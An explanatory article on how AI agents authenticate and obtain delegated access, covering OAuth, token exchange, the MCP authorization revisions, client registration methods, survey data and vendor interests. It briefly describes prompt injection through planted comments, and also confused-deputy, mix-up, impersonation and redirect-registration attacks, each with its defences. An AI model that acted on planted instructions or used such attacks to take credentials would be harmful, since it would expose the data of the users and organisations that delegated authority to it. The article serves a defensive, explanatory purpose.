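# The contest to set authentication standards for AI agents

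## How AI agents prove who they are, and who wants to set the rules

An AI agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as calling other programs, for a person or an organisation. Before an agent can read or change anything in another program, it must show who is making the request and on whose authority. People do this with passwords and company logins, and conventional programs do it with keys that a developer stored in advance, but neither method suits agents well. Cloud operators, identity companies, AI laboratories, open-source projects and startups are promoting alternatives through both shared standards and products, and each wants its own approach to become the norm.

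Suppose an employee of a manufacturer asks an agent to read a customer's record in the company's sales system and post a summary to a distributor's project tracker. The employee could do this by hand in five minutes with two browser tabs, but giving the task to an agent raises questions that are easy to overlook when a person does it.

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. Here, that means confirming that the request comes from this agent, working for this employee. Authorization means deciding whether the requester may do what it asks, for instance whether the employee may see this customer's record. Delegation means one party giving another limited authority to act for it. The employee has let the agent read one record and post one summary, and presumably nothing else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues,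 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes authentication from authorization because the two fail differently. An agent can present a valid credential and still make a request it isn't allowed to make.

### An ordinary OAuth login

Most of the proposals build on OAuth, the most widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the current version, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). Before OAuth, someone who wanted a printing website to fetch pictures from a photo-storage website gave the printing site their storage password. The printing site had to store that password and could reach everything in the account. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other program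 that used it.

OAuth adds an authorization server, which issues access tokens. In the example, the agent is what OAuth calls the client, and the sales system is the resource server. The agent sends the employee's browser to the authorization server. The employee logs in there, so the password never reaches the agent. A consent screen lists the access the agent is requesting, such as reading sales records. If the employee agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a short code. The agent presents that code to the authorization server, along with proof that it is the registered client, and receives an access token, a short-lived credential that it attaches to each request. The sales system checks the token and returns the record.

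A token can also carry an audience, which matters a good deal for agents. The audience is the service the authorization server issued the token for, and other services should refuse the token. Hardt's text allows one authorization server to issue tokens that several services accept, and many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If the manufacturer's payroll system accepts the same token as its sales system, any program that obtained the token to read sales records can also get into the payroll system. An audience naming only the sales system would give the payroll system a reason to refuse the token.

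### Where agents strain the design

The consent screen needs a person to click "allow", and nobody is there when an agent posts its summary every Monday at three in the morning. OAuth has a mode for programs that run alone, called client credentials, in which the program logs in as itself under an arrangement made beforehand. That suits a nightly backup, but the agent is acting for the employee, and client credentials leave the employee's name out of the transaction. A refresh token, which a client can trade for new access tokens after the old ones expire, lets the agent keep working under an earlier consent. It does not help when the job needs more access than the employee approved. The Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source foundation that hosts several agent protocols, says agent tasks typically run for long periods across several systems and need extra privileges as new information comes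 in.

OAuth's early users also knew their counterparts. The printing site's developers chose which photo stores to support and registered with each one. An agent may not encounter the distributor's tracker until the employee mentions it. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the network-security vendor Tigera, describes the resulting pattern, in which one client finds and talks to many servers while it is running, and each may have a different authorization server behind it. A client that deals with a dozen authorization servers at once is open to a mix-up attack, in which an attacker gets the client to attribute a response to the wrong server without breaking any cryptography. There are many possible counterparts. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

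The length of the delegation chain is another problem. The login above involved one client and one service. Company agents often run as separate services, so the employee's chat window calls the agent, which then calls the tracker. After reviewing about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge in *AI Identity* that OAuth handles one hop of delegation well, but that nobody has deployed a standard for verifying a chain of several hops.

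### The confused deputy

Long chains bring back an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with broad access uses it on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Suppose the manufacturer gives its agent an account that can read every sales record, because that was quicker than working out which ones it needs. A temporary worker with no access to the sales system asks the agent for a customer's order history. The sales system checks the agent's account, finds it valid and releases the history, so the worker gets data they aren't allowed to see even though every authentication step succeeded.

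Agents act on text they read, so even an outsider can give one instructions by planting them in a comment on the tracker or the notes field of a sales record. This technique is known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues class it as a way around authorization, since the agent follows the planted text using the authority a real user gave it. They want permission decided each time an agent calls a tool, instead of granted broadly at the start.

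### Whose token goes to the tracker?

In the chain described earlier, the chat window has logged the employee in and holds a token whose audience is the agent. The agent now needs a different token to call the tracker. If the employee is still at the keyboard, the agent could open another consent screen. Otherwise, a developer has three main options.

The agent can use its own token, which is the easiest option to deploy but also how confused deputies arise. The tracker's log shows only that the agent posted something, and the tracker cannot apply the employee's permissions because it never receives the employee's name. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) describes an agent that can export 50,000 customer records because its service account has permission to.

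The agent can instead forward the employee's token unchanged. The token still names the employee, but its audience, the service it was issued for, is the agent rather than the tracker. A tracker that accepts it isn't checking audiences and will presumably accept tokens issued for other services too. Worse, the distributor now holds a working credential for the manufacturer's agent. Until the token expires, anyone with access to the tracker's logs could use it to pose as the employee and ask the agent for the sales record.

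The remaining option is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in an IETF standard usually cited by its number, RFC 8693. The agent sends an authorization server the employee's token as the "subject token", adds an "actor token" that identifies the agent itself, and names the service it intends to call. The server checks both tokens, applies whatever policy it has for that service and issues a new token that is good only there. Decoded, such a token for the example might look like this:

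```json
{
  "iss": "login.distributor.example",
  "aud": "tracker.distributor.example",
  "exp": 1796470860,
  "scope": "post-summary",
  "sub": "employee@manufacturer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-agent.manufacturer.example"
  }
}
```

The "iss" line names the issuer, "aud" names the audience, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The outer "sub" (subject) is the employee, and the "act" (actor) entry is the agent. The tracker can use these lines to enforce a rule such as "this employee, through this agent, may post summaries", and an investigator can later see who made the request and which agent carried it out.

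If the request omits the actor token, the server can only issue a token without "act". Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and the agent's call appears in the tracker as the employee's own. With "act", it is delegation, and the agent keeps a separate identity. Impersonation is practical in that older systems built only for human users will accept the token without changes, but it leaves no record of the agent's part.

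The standard also covers longer chains. If the agent hands the posting to a second agent, which makes its own exchange, the second agent becomes the outer "act" and the first moves inside it. But the standard requires the receiving service to base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. A distributor that distrusts the first agent can see its name in the token, but the standard doesn't allow the distributor to refuse the request for that reason. The standard therefore provides a format for a chain, but Otsuka and colleagues find that a deployed way to check one is missing.

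RFC 8693 leaves other things open too. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token with both names in it. Cancelling the employee's original token does not automatically cancel the tokens derived from it, which is one reason to keep those short-lived; a sample token in the standard lasts sixty seconds. The standard also places no requirements on the trust between the parties, and does not explain why the distributor's authorization server should accept a token from the manufacturer's. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications supply "act" without a consistent way to use it across different kinds of token, and proposes one. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and so far has no standing as a standard.

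Even a well-made token exchange only reduces the confused-deputy problem. It stops the temporary worker, because the token would name that worker as "sub" and the sales system would refuse the request. It does much less against planted instructions. If a hostile comment leads the agent to copy out a different customer's record, and the employee is allowed to read that record, the token would be accurate and the sales system would let the agent read it.

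### MCP and A2A

Much of the traffic that raises these questions runs over two open protocols. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), was started by the AI company Anthropic and is a common way for AI applications to reach tools and data. The owner of the sales system puts an MCP server in front of it, which lists the available operations ("find customer", "read record"), and any application with an MCP client can call them without custom code. In OAuth terms, according to WorkOS (2026), a startup that sells login components to software makers, the MCP server is the resource server, the agent or the application hosting it is the client, and a separate authorization server issues the tokens. The current edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires clients to name the intended service when they request a token, and requires servers to check that each token was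 meant for them. It also bans forwarding tokens. Zuplo, a vendor of API gateways, divides this ban into two rules. A server must not accept a token issued for another service, and it must not send the token it received on to the next system. These requirements apply only to those who use MCP's authorization rules, which are optional. If an operator skips them, the server cannot tell which user is behind a request and may give everyone the same access, as Christian Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different*. The rules have also changed quickly, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may lag behind.

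Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that came from Google, connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do, and other agents read the card and hand over tasks. A signature on the card lets a reader detect tampering. In the example, the manufacturer's agent might pass its summary to one of the distributor's agents, which would post it to the tracker. According to Otsuka and colleagues, A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorization to other protocols. An A2A handover followed by an MCP call is already two hops, and Trent argues that this is where the user's identity usually disappears and a service account takes over. In September 2026 A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, but the token that travels between the two protocols still depends on the developer or product.

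### The competitors and their interests

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud operators (here Amazon, Microsoft and Google), sell the computing on which many agents run. Each already has a system of accounts and permissions that its customers have spent years configuring. Building agent identity into that system gives customers another reason to run their agents in the same cloud. Microsoft also charges directly for managing agents. Trent puts the price of Agent 365, Microsoft's registry and governance service for agents, at $15 a month for each human user, on top of a qualifying Microsoft licence; a larger bundle that includes it costs $99.

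Identity vendors such as Okta sell identity providers, the systems where an organisation's users log in. Microsoft sells a competing product, Entra ID. Okta's *Survey* urges software makers to adopt a protocol called Cross App Access (XAA), so that customers can restrict and revoke agents' access through their own identity provider. The advice is reasonable on security grounds, but following it would also route each new agent through the kind of product Okta sells.

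AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models and the agents built on them. These products become more useful with every sales system and project tracker they can reach, so the laboratories gain from connections that are cheap to build and that no single cloud provider controls. An elaborate approval process drives users away, but a string of thefts through badly secured connections would probably hurt the laboratories more, because large companies would stop connecting anything valuable.

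The maintainers of open-source projects sell nothing in that role, but they have an interest in keeping a specification stable enough that thousands of developers can implement it without their software breaking at each revision. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by MCP's two lead maintainers, lists agent identity and security for large organisations among five priorities. By November the two maintainers had settled on two releases a year. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) explains that the people who maintain MCP's software libraries need to know when the specification will stop changing. Security fixes, however, create pressure for frequent revision.

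Startups mostly sell software that connects other companies' systems. Aembit offers a central place to set and enforce access rules for agents and other running programs. Strata Identity sells software that separates applications from any particular identity provider, so that a customer can use several or switch between them. Both depend on customers having a mixture of clouds and login systems. If one large cloud provider's accounts worked everywhere, customers would have little need for either product. For now the mixture persists, and Otsuka and colleagues found that the products on the market use incompatible credential formats and define delegation differently. A shared standard would make a startup's product easier to build, but also easier for a larger rival to copy.

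### What organisations do now

Current practice is well behind the designs. The largest recent survey comes from Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* that Postman questioned nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. A quarter of the organisations already had agents calling their APIs in production, but about four in ten respondents had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program, which leaves the company no separate identity to cut off when an agent goes wrong. About a third gave agents their own identity, and 9% had a process for retiring one.

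Shared credentials are more common at better-organised companies. Among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not work this way at all. The better-organised companies also run many more agents, which may explain the gap. Postman's researchers warn that the figures show only correlation, and that executives and directors are over-represented in the better-organised group. Postman also has a stake in the subject. Its first recommendation is to give each agent an identity, and in *Enterprises* (Chehab, 2026) the company promotes Passport, its own product for controlling agents' access to APIs.

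Smaller surveys with similar sponsors had similar results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions; the Alliance, an industry non-profit, did the analysis. Fifty-two per cent said their organisations use workload identities (credentials issued to a running program) for agents, 43% use shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds from the same survey that 36% give agents a dedicated identity. The figures overlap because many organisations use several of these methods. An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), funded by Strata, had 285 responses from September and October 2025. It found that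 44% were using or planning to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Those two figures are hard to interpret as current practice because they include planned use.

The two surveys' samples differ. In Aembit's, 85% of respondents had agents in production, while in Postman's a quarter had agents calling APIs in production, and the wording alone can't explain so wide a gap. The surveys nearly agree on dedicated identities, at 36% and about a third, so that is probably the safest figure to use from either. The opening example is also close to ordinary practice. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built inside sales systems and project trackers often run on employees' own credentials.

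Respondents to the Aembit survey also chose what would most help their organisations use more agents safely. Fifty-two per cent chose a live view of what their agents are doing, 45% a clear separation between agent and human identities, and 30% standardised authentication methods. These preferences favour suppliers that can soon show customers what their agents are doing, whatever credential format those suppliers use.

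## How an agent registers with a service it has never met

The logins described so far assume that the authorization server already has a record of the program requesting a token. Client registration creates that record. Traditionally, the developer opens an account with the service, fills in a form with the program's name and a redirect address, and receives an identifier called a client ID, sometimes with a secret. The consent screen shows the program's name. After the user approves, the authorization server sends the user's browser to the redirect address with the code. If an attacker could register a well-known program's name with their own redirect address, a user who clicked "allow" would send the code to the attacker.

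With MCP, a user can paste a server's address into the client, so the service may be one that the client's developer never chose. In *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (2025), Aaron Parecki, director of identity standards at Okta, compares this to email, where Mozilla can't register its Thunderbird mail program with every mail server in the world.

If 50 clients must work with 1,000 servers, each with its own authorization server, registering every pair by hand would take 50,000 registrations. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than four working years, and each additional client would add another 1,000 registrations. Two methods automate registration.

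### Dynamic Client Registration

Dynamic Client Registration, which the IETF published as RFC 7591, replaces the form with a web request. The client looks up the address of the registration endpoint in a public file that describes the authorization server, then sends its own details there. In the running example, the manufacturer's agent might send this to the distributor:

```http
POST /register HTTP/1.1
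Host: login.distributor.example
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_name": "Summary Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none",
  "application_type": "native"
}
```

The distributor's authorization server stores these details and replies with a client ID, such as "c-83f19a". The agent saves the ID and starts an ordinary OAuth login with it. The redirect address is 127.0.0.1, which means "this same computer", because the agent runs on the employee's laptop and waits there for the browser to deliver the code. The value "none" means the agent has no secret to authenticate itself with, because anyone could download the program and extract a secret stored in it.

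The sender supplies its own name and redirect address, and nothing in the request proves that it is the Summary Agent. In an open system, the server has to accept such requests from senders it doesn't know. Parecki argued that most commercial services would never allow automatic registration on their main APIs. Google, for instance, makes developers sign in before they register a client, so it knows whose account each client belongs to. With automatic registration, it would lose that information.

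Such an endpoint is also a nuisance to run, for reasons listed in an August 2025 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Each installation usually registers separately, so one person using Claude Desktop on a Windows machine and a Mac creates two records, and an administrator may find hundreds of entries for the same application. The server has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired. Anyone can also flood the endpoint with anonymous requests, each of which writes to a database. Automation saves people from filling in the 50,000 forms, but the servers still have to store at least 50,000 records. If each of the 50 clients had 200 installations, and each installation connected to ten servers, the servers would hold 100,000 records in total.

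### Client ID Metadata Documents

With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client doesn't register at all. Its developer publishes a short description at a web address, and that address serves as the client ID everywhere. The manufacturer might publish this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://summary-agent.manufacturer.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Summary Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
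  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The agent then opens the employee's browser at the distributor's login page with a request like this one, shown without the encoding that real addresses need:

```
https://login.distributor.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://summary-agent.manufacturer.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
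  &resource=https://tracker.distributor.example
  &code_challenge=...
```

When the employee logs in, the authorization server downloads the client's document, because the client ID is a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the server to check that the "client_id" in the document matches the address exactly, that the document is valid and complete, and that it lists the redirect address in the request. The server may also check the domain against its own list. If everything passes, the consent screen appears with the client's name, and the login continues as usual. The server can keep a copy of the document for next time. Fifty clients need 50 documents, regardless of how many servers there are or how many people install the clients.

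Here the authorization server relies on control of a domain. Only someone who can publish files at manufacturer.example can change the Summary Agent's name or redirect addresses. Each server can set its own policy, as Carleton and Parecki (2025) stress in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, the proposal that brought the method into MCP. An open server can accept any client with a secure web address, while the distributor could accept only clients from the manufacturer and two or three other partners. Because every installation of the Summary Agent has the same ID, the distributor could also block them all with a single rule.

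One drawback is that a developer who ships only a desktop program now has to host a file online, though most already have a website. Another is that the authorization server has to fetch a file from an address that a stranger supplied, and an attacker could supply the address of a private administration page inside the server's own network. Carleton and Parecki recommend checking where the address leads, limiting the size and duration of the download, and fetching nothing until the user has logged in.

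### Impersonation on the desktop

A domain does not prove that its owner is honest. An attacker can buy a domain that resembles the manufacturer's and publish a document with the name "Summary Agent", and a careless user may approve it. Servers can help by showing the domain prominently on the consent screen and warning users about unfamiliar domains. They can do the same with Dynamic Client Registration, but there the domain comes only from the redirect address, and a desktop program's redirect address has no domain.

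Desktop programs remain vulnerable to impersonation under either method. A hostile program running on the employee's laptop can start a login with the Summary Agent's genuine client ID and listen at the same local address, 127.0.0.1:3000. The distributor's server downloads the genuine document, and every check passes. The employee sees the right name and clicks "allow", and the browser delivers the code to the hostile program.

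PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), OAuth's usual protection for programs without secrets, does not stop this attack. The client generates a random value for each login, sends a scrambled version of it at the start (the "code_challenge" above), and must present the original along with the code. This protects against a thief who intercepts someone else's code, but here the hostile program began the login itself and has the original value. An attacker who can install software on the laptop may have simpler options, but this attack is hard to notice because both the server and the employee see correct information.

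A partial remedy is for the developer's servers to sign a short-lived statement that a particular copy of the program is genuine. Carleton and Parecki suggest that phone makers' tools, Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity, could supply the evidence for this statement, but those tools aren't available everywhere. They also concede that an attacker could relay requests to the developer's signing service. Their proposal doesn't solve the problem, and they describe the risk as the same as with Dynamic Client Registration. MCP allows clients to authenticate with a signing key but doesn't require it.

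### March 2025: the server issues its own tokens

MCP tried other approaches before adopting metadata documents. Its first version, in November 2024, treated servers mainly as programs on the user's machine and required no authentication. The March 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), added OAuth. A client had to look for the authorization server's description at the root of the MCP server's domain. If it found none, it used the fixed paths /authorize, /token and /register on that domain. The revision strongly recommended Dynamic Client Registration because clients cannot know all servers in advance.

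This suited makers of clients, Anthropic included, because a client needed only a server's address to connect. It was less convenient for companies that already had a working login system. The text allowed a separate authorization server, but clients had to look for it through the MCP server's domain. A company that wanted its existing system to handle logins therefore had to make the MCP server a go-between. The MCP server would send the user to the company login, receive a token, issue its own token, and keep track of which belonged to which.

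Kenton Varda, a Cloudflare engineer whom Willison (2025) quotes, thought Dynamic Client Registration might be the most important part of the specification, but said that "practically nobody actually implemented" it before MCP. So companies that already sold or ran authorization servers would have had to add it.

Parecki published his criticism on 3 April 2025, about a week after the revision came out. He agreed that a client should be able to start with only a server's address, but he thought the problem was smaller than the arguments about it suggested. OAuth had always allowed one system to hold the data and another to issue tokens. The only obstacle was the lookup rule, and a nearly finished IETF document, Protected Resource Metadata, offered a replacement. Under it, an MCP server publishes a small file naming the authorization servers it accepts, and the client then contacts one of them.

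Parecki also opposed some of the other proposed remedies, including one that would have MCP servers accept tokens directly from a company's identity provider. He wanted each MCP server to have an authorization server that issued tokens only for it, even if that authorization server had no login page and passed users to another system. PayPal had already built its MCP server this way. Its new authorization address redirected users to PayPal's ordinary login, and the redirect was invisible to the client.

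Den Delimarsky, now one of MCP's two lead maintainers, responded four days later with *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*, a proposal posted under the username localden (2025). It would have made an outside identity provider the default, so that fewer developers had to write OAuth code and risk making mistakes. The proposal credited Parecki among its contributors and raised his preferred document as an open question because it was still a draft. The IETF resolved that concern on 23 April by publishing the document as RFC 9728.

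### June 2025: separation and resource indicators

The revision of 18 June adopted the separation. According to its changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025), MCP servers became OAuth resource servers, and clients use RFC 9728 to find the matching authorization server. The client first calls the MCP server without a token. The server returns the web's standard "unauthorized" error, which includes the address of its metadata file. The client reads that file to learn which authorization server to use, then reads that server's own metadata to find its login and token addresses.

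Parecki added a note to his April post saying that MCP had adopted his changes. When the revision appeared, Parecki (2025) thanked nine people for their part in long discussions, including Delimarsky and MCP's co-inventor David Soria Parra. The new arrangement favoured sellers of authorization servers, including Okta and Microsoft, because an MCP developer could now use one of their products. Self-hosted and open-source authorization servers benefited in the same way, as did companies like PayPal that had built their own.

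Separation created a new danger, however, because an MCP server could now name any authorization server. Will Bartlett, another contributor, gave an example in the discussion under Delimarsky's proposal. A user connects a client to an unofficial Spotify server run by a criminal. The server names Google as its authorization server and requests permission to read files in Google Drive. A client that complies obtains a Google token and sends it to the criminal's server.

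Resource indicators are meant to prevent this. A client adds the "resource" parameter, defined in RFC 8707, to identify the service the token is for, as in the sample request above. Google could then see that a Spotify lookalike was asking for Drive files, and refuse. Nate Barbettini, a reviewer, asked whether MCP should require the parameter when many authorization servers ignored it and OAuth 2.1, the draft update of OAuth that MCP builds on, did not require it. Another participant, who ran an MCP server, wanted it required because criminals could imitate that server and collect valid tokens.

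Another objection, harder to answer, was that an authorization server that doesn't support the parameter will usually ignore it and issue the token anyway, and the client has no way to tell. One suggestion was to accept only authorization servers on the same domain as the MCP server, as browsers do with some web content. A participant replied that this would shut out third-party providers such as Okta, and the idea did not get into the specification.

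The June revision made the parameter compulsory and introduced MCP's current rule that servers check each token's audience. That check protects an honest server from tokens issued for others, but it doesn't stop a dishonest server from using a Google token at Google. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), still requires clients to send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it. The protection in the Spotify example therefore depends on whether Google, or whichever provider the criminal names, supports the parameter.

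### November 2025: a web address instead of a registration

The June revision still recommended Dynamic Client Registration, although the alternative of using web addresses as client IDs had been available from the start. In an early discussion on the project's GitHub pages, *Authentication with OAuth Indieauth to simplify registration*, Parecki pointed out that the social network Bluesky already used this method because its developers wanted to avoid the complications of dynamic registration. Mastodon, a rival network, had chosen dynamic registration and later documented the problems it caused.

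Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer, and Parecki filed their formal proposal in July 2025. It responded to complaints, mostly from people running MCP servers, who disliked the growing databases and could not tell one client from another. The November revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommended metadata documents and demoted Dynamic Client Registration to an option, seventeen days after Willison posted Varda's praise for it.

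Parecki co-authored the MCP proposal, wrote the Internet-Draft it relied on, and worked for Okta, which sells authorization servers. Any competitor can implement the draft, and the operators' complaints were real, so the change doesn't look like a favour to Okta alone. But it did suit established identity vendors, who could support unfamiliar clients without running an open registration endpoint. In *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), Auth0, which Okta owns, welcomed both the change and Cross App Access, the Okta-backed protocol behind the extension that lets an employer approve agents' access centrally. In *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (2025), Parecki described the work as moving MCP beyond hobbyists towards large organisations.

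Client makers with a website lost little and gained a client ID that works everywhere. Developers of small open-source desktop clients were worse off because they now needed a reliable place to host a file.

Two other November changes helped existing systems. The changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025), lists support for OpenID Connect Discovery. OpenID Connect is the layer on top of OAuth that identifies who has logged in to a program, and many login systems already publish their settings in its Discovery format. Companies with such systems no longer had to publish a second description in OAuth's format. The revision also let a client request a little access at first and more when a task required it, so the first consent screen could be shorter.

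### July 2026: issuer checks and a deadline

The revision of 28 July 2026 went further and deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The method still works, but new software should not adopt it. The revision also introduced a minimum notice period of twelve months, so the maintainers can't remove dynamic registration before late July 2027. Clients that support every method now look first for an ID that somebody set up by hand, then try a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and finally ask the user to type in an ID.

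The maintainers are replacing a published IETF standard with an Internet-Draft, and MCP's current rules refer to an early version of that draft. Carleton and Parecki had listed relying on a draft among the risks, noting that hardly anyone besides Bluesky had adopted the method. They answered that dynamic registration had practical problems despite being a published standard. Authorization servers that support neither method work only with clients whose IDs were arranged in advance, which is an obstacle for customers who later want to change suppliers.

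The main security addition was a check against the mix-up attack. Suppose the employee connects the agent to a weather tool that an attacker runs. The agent sends the browser to the attacker's authorization server, which redirects it to the distributor's real login page. The employee logs in and approves. The agent receives the code, treats it as issued by the attacker's server, and sends it there to redeem, along with the PKCE value. The attacker then uses both at the distributor to get a token for the tracker.

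RFC 9207 adds one field, "iss", to the response that carries the code, to identify the authorization server that issued it. The agent has already recorded which server it expects, and compares the two identifiers character by character before sending the code anywhere. Here it would find the distributor's identifier where it expected the attacker's, and would not send the code.

MCP requires clients to make the comparison whenever the field is present, and to reject a response without it if the server has advertised the feature. If the server has not advertised the feature and omits the field, the client proceeds without the check. For now, authorization servers "should" include the field but don't have to, so older products don't need an immediate update. According to the specification, a later revision will probably make the field compulsory.

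Clients must now state what kind of program they are when they register, because login systems that follow OpenID Connect otherwise assume a new client is a website, and many then reject a redirect to the user's own computer. A client must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate and never try them on another. This rule hardly affects clients with metadata documents, because their ID is public and the same on every server.

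The release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), attributes this work to a year of conversations with implementers, who spent most of their integration time on authorization. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that OAuth and OpenID Connect deployments had already used all of these ideas for years. Companies with mature login systems therefore had the least to change. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all endorsed the release, but their statements were mostly about a different change, which makes MCP servers easier to run across many machines. Microsoft's statement also mentioned centrally managed identity.

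### How many servers require authentication?

All of these rules bind only those who choose to use them. The latest measurement of public servers comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. In a study dated May 2026, they collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and sent each one an MCP greeting. They found 7,973 live servers:

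| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About six in ten servers required some form of authentication, and just over half of those used OAuth. In these figures, a forgotten demonstration counts as much as a busy commercial service. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One was an internal customer database that its owner had exposed by mistake, with more than 5,000 records including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. The study covers only servers reachable from the public internet, not those inside company networks or on users' own machines.

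*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) repeats the result of an older scan, from 2025, in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues' result suggests improvement since then, but the two teams drew different samples, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers (46%) advertised Dynamic Client Registration. They tested 119 of these in depth and found at least one flaw in every one. Registration flaws affected 96.6%, typically because the server let anyone register any redirect address anonymously. An attacker can then obtain a valid client ID, send a victim a link to the genuine login page, and receive the resulting authorization code. Some servers also failed to show the user where the code would go.

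That rate does not describe OAuth servers in general, because the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration. They could not automate tests of the others. They also had to drop 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls, which may well have been better protected. Accepting unknown redirect addresses from unknown clients is also close to what open registration is for. The result is therefore stronger support for the maintainers' decision to deprecate the method than evidence of fault by individual operators, who had largely built what the specification recommended until November 2025.

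## Letting an employer's login system approve an agent's access

Even when an agent can register anywhere, each employee still has to approve it at every service. A company with 2,000 employees and seven services needs 14,000 approvals. At thirty seconds each, they would take about 117 hours, and a second AI application would double that. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a company of about this size. Cameron Leavenworth, an IT engineer probably employed by Ramp, which makes expense-management software, recalls that each new hire used to face a queue of approvals. Now 2,000 employees get their connections through Okta when they log in to Claude.

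The hours are probably the smaller problem. A consent screen links two programs directly, so the company's identity provider has no record of the link. Administrators can't set one policy for everybody, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Okta adds that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may stop reading it and approve risky access. But the alternatives to consent screens could be worse. Bil Harmer, a security chief whom Anthropic quotes, says that using the database service Supabase through Claude once required being an organisation owner or giving everyone on the team a personal access token.

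Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension, moves the approval to the identity provider. An administrator approves a service once for a group, such as the sales department, and the service is then connected when members log in. The extension uses an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant), a signed statement from an identity provider that a client can exchange for an access token at another company's service. Okta calls the same method Cross App Access.

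### From login to access token

In the running example, the manufacturer's agent wants to post a summary to the distributor's tracker. Token exchange gave it a way to ask for the right token, but no reason for the distributor to trust a statement from the manufacturer. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, find that reason in single sign-on, the arrangement in which a service lets people log in through their employer's identity provider. If the tracker already relies on the manufacturer's provider to identify its employees, it can rely on the same provider when an agent connects for them. The process then has five steps:

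1. The employee logs in to the agent through the manufacturer's identity provider. The agent receives an ID token, a signed record of who logged in.
2. The agent sends the ID token back to the identity provider, and names the authorization server it wants to approach and the access it needs.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this agent, then applies the administrator's rules. If they allow the request, it returns an ID-JAG, perhaps with less access than the agent wanted.
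4. The agent sends the ID-JAG to the distributor's authorization server and authenticates itself there with its own key or secret.
5. The distributor's authorization server checks the ID-JAG and issues an ordinary access token, which the agent presents to the tracker.

The employee sees only the login. The agent can't skip the middle steps by sending the ID token straight to the distributor, because the audience of an ID token is the program the person logged in to. The audience of an ID-JAG is the other company's authorization server. Decoded, the one in the example might look like this:

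```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "U019488",
  "email": "employee@manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://login.distributor.example",
  "client_id": "https://summary-agent.manufacturer.example/service.json",
  "resource": "https://tracker.distributor.example",
  "scope": "post-summary",
  "jti": "7d1c40aa",
  "iat": 1796470800,
  "exp": 1796471100
}
```

The distributor's authorization server does most of the checking:

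| Field | Contents | What the distributor's server checks |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The manufacturer's identity provider | The signature is genuine, and an administrator has listed this provider as trusted |
| sub, email | The employee | Which tracker account belongs to this person |
| aud | The distributor's authorization server | The address is its own |
| client_id | The agent | The same agent has just authenticated itself |
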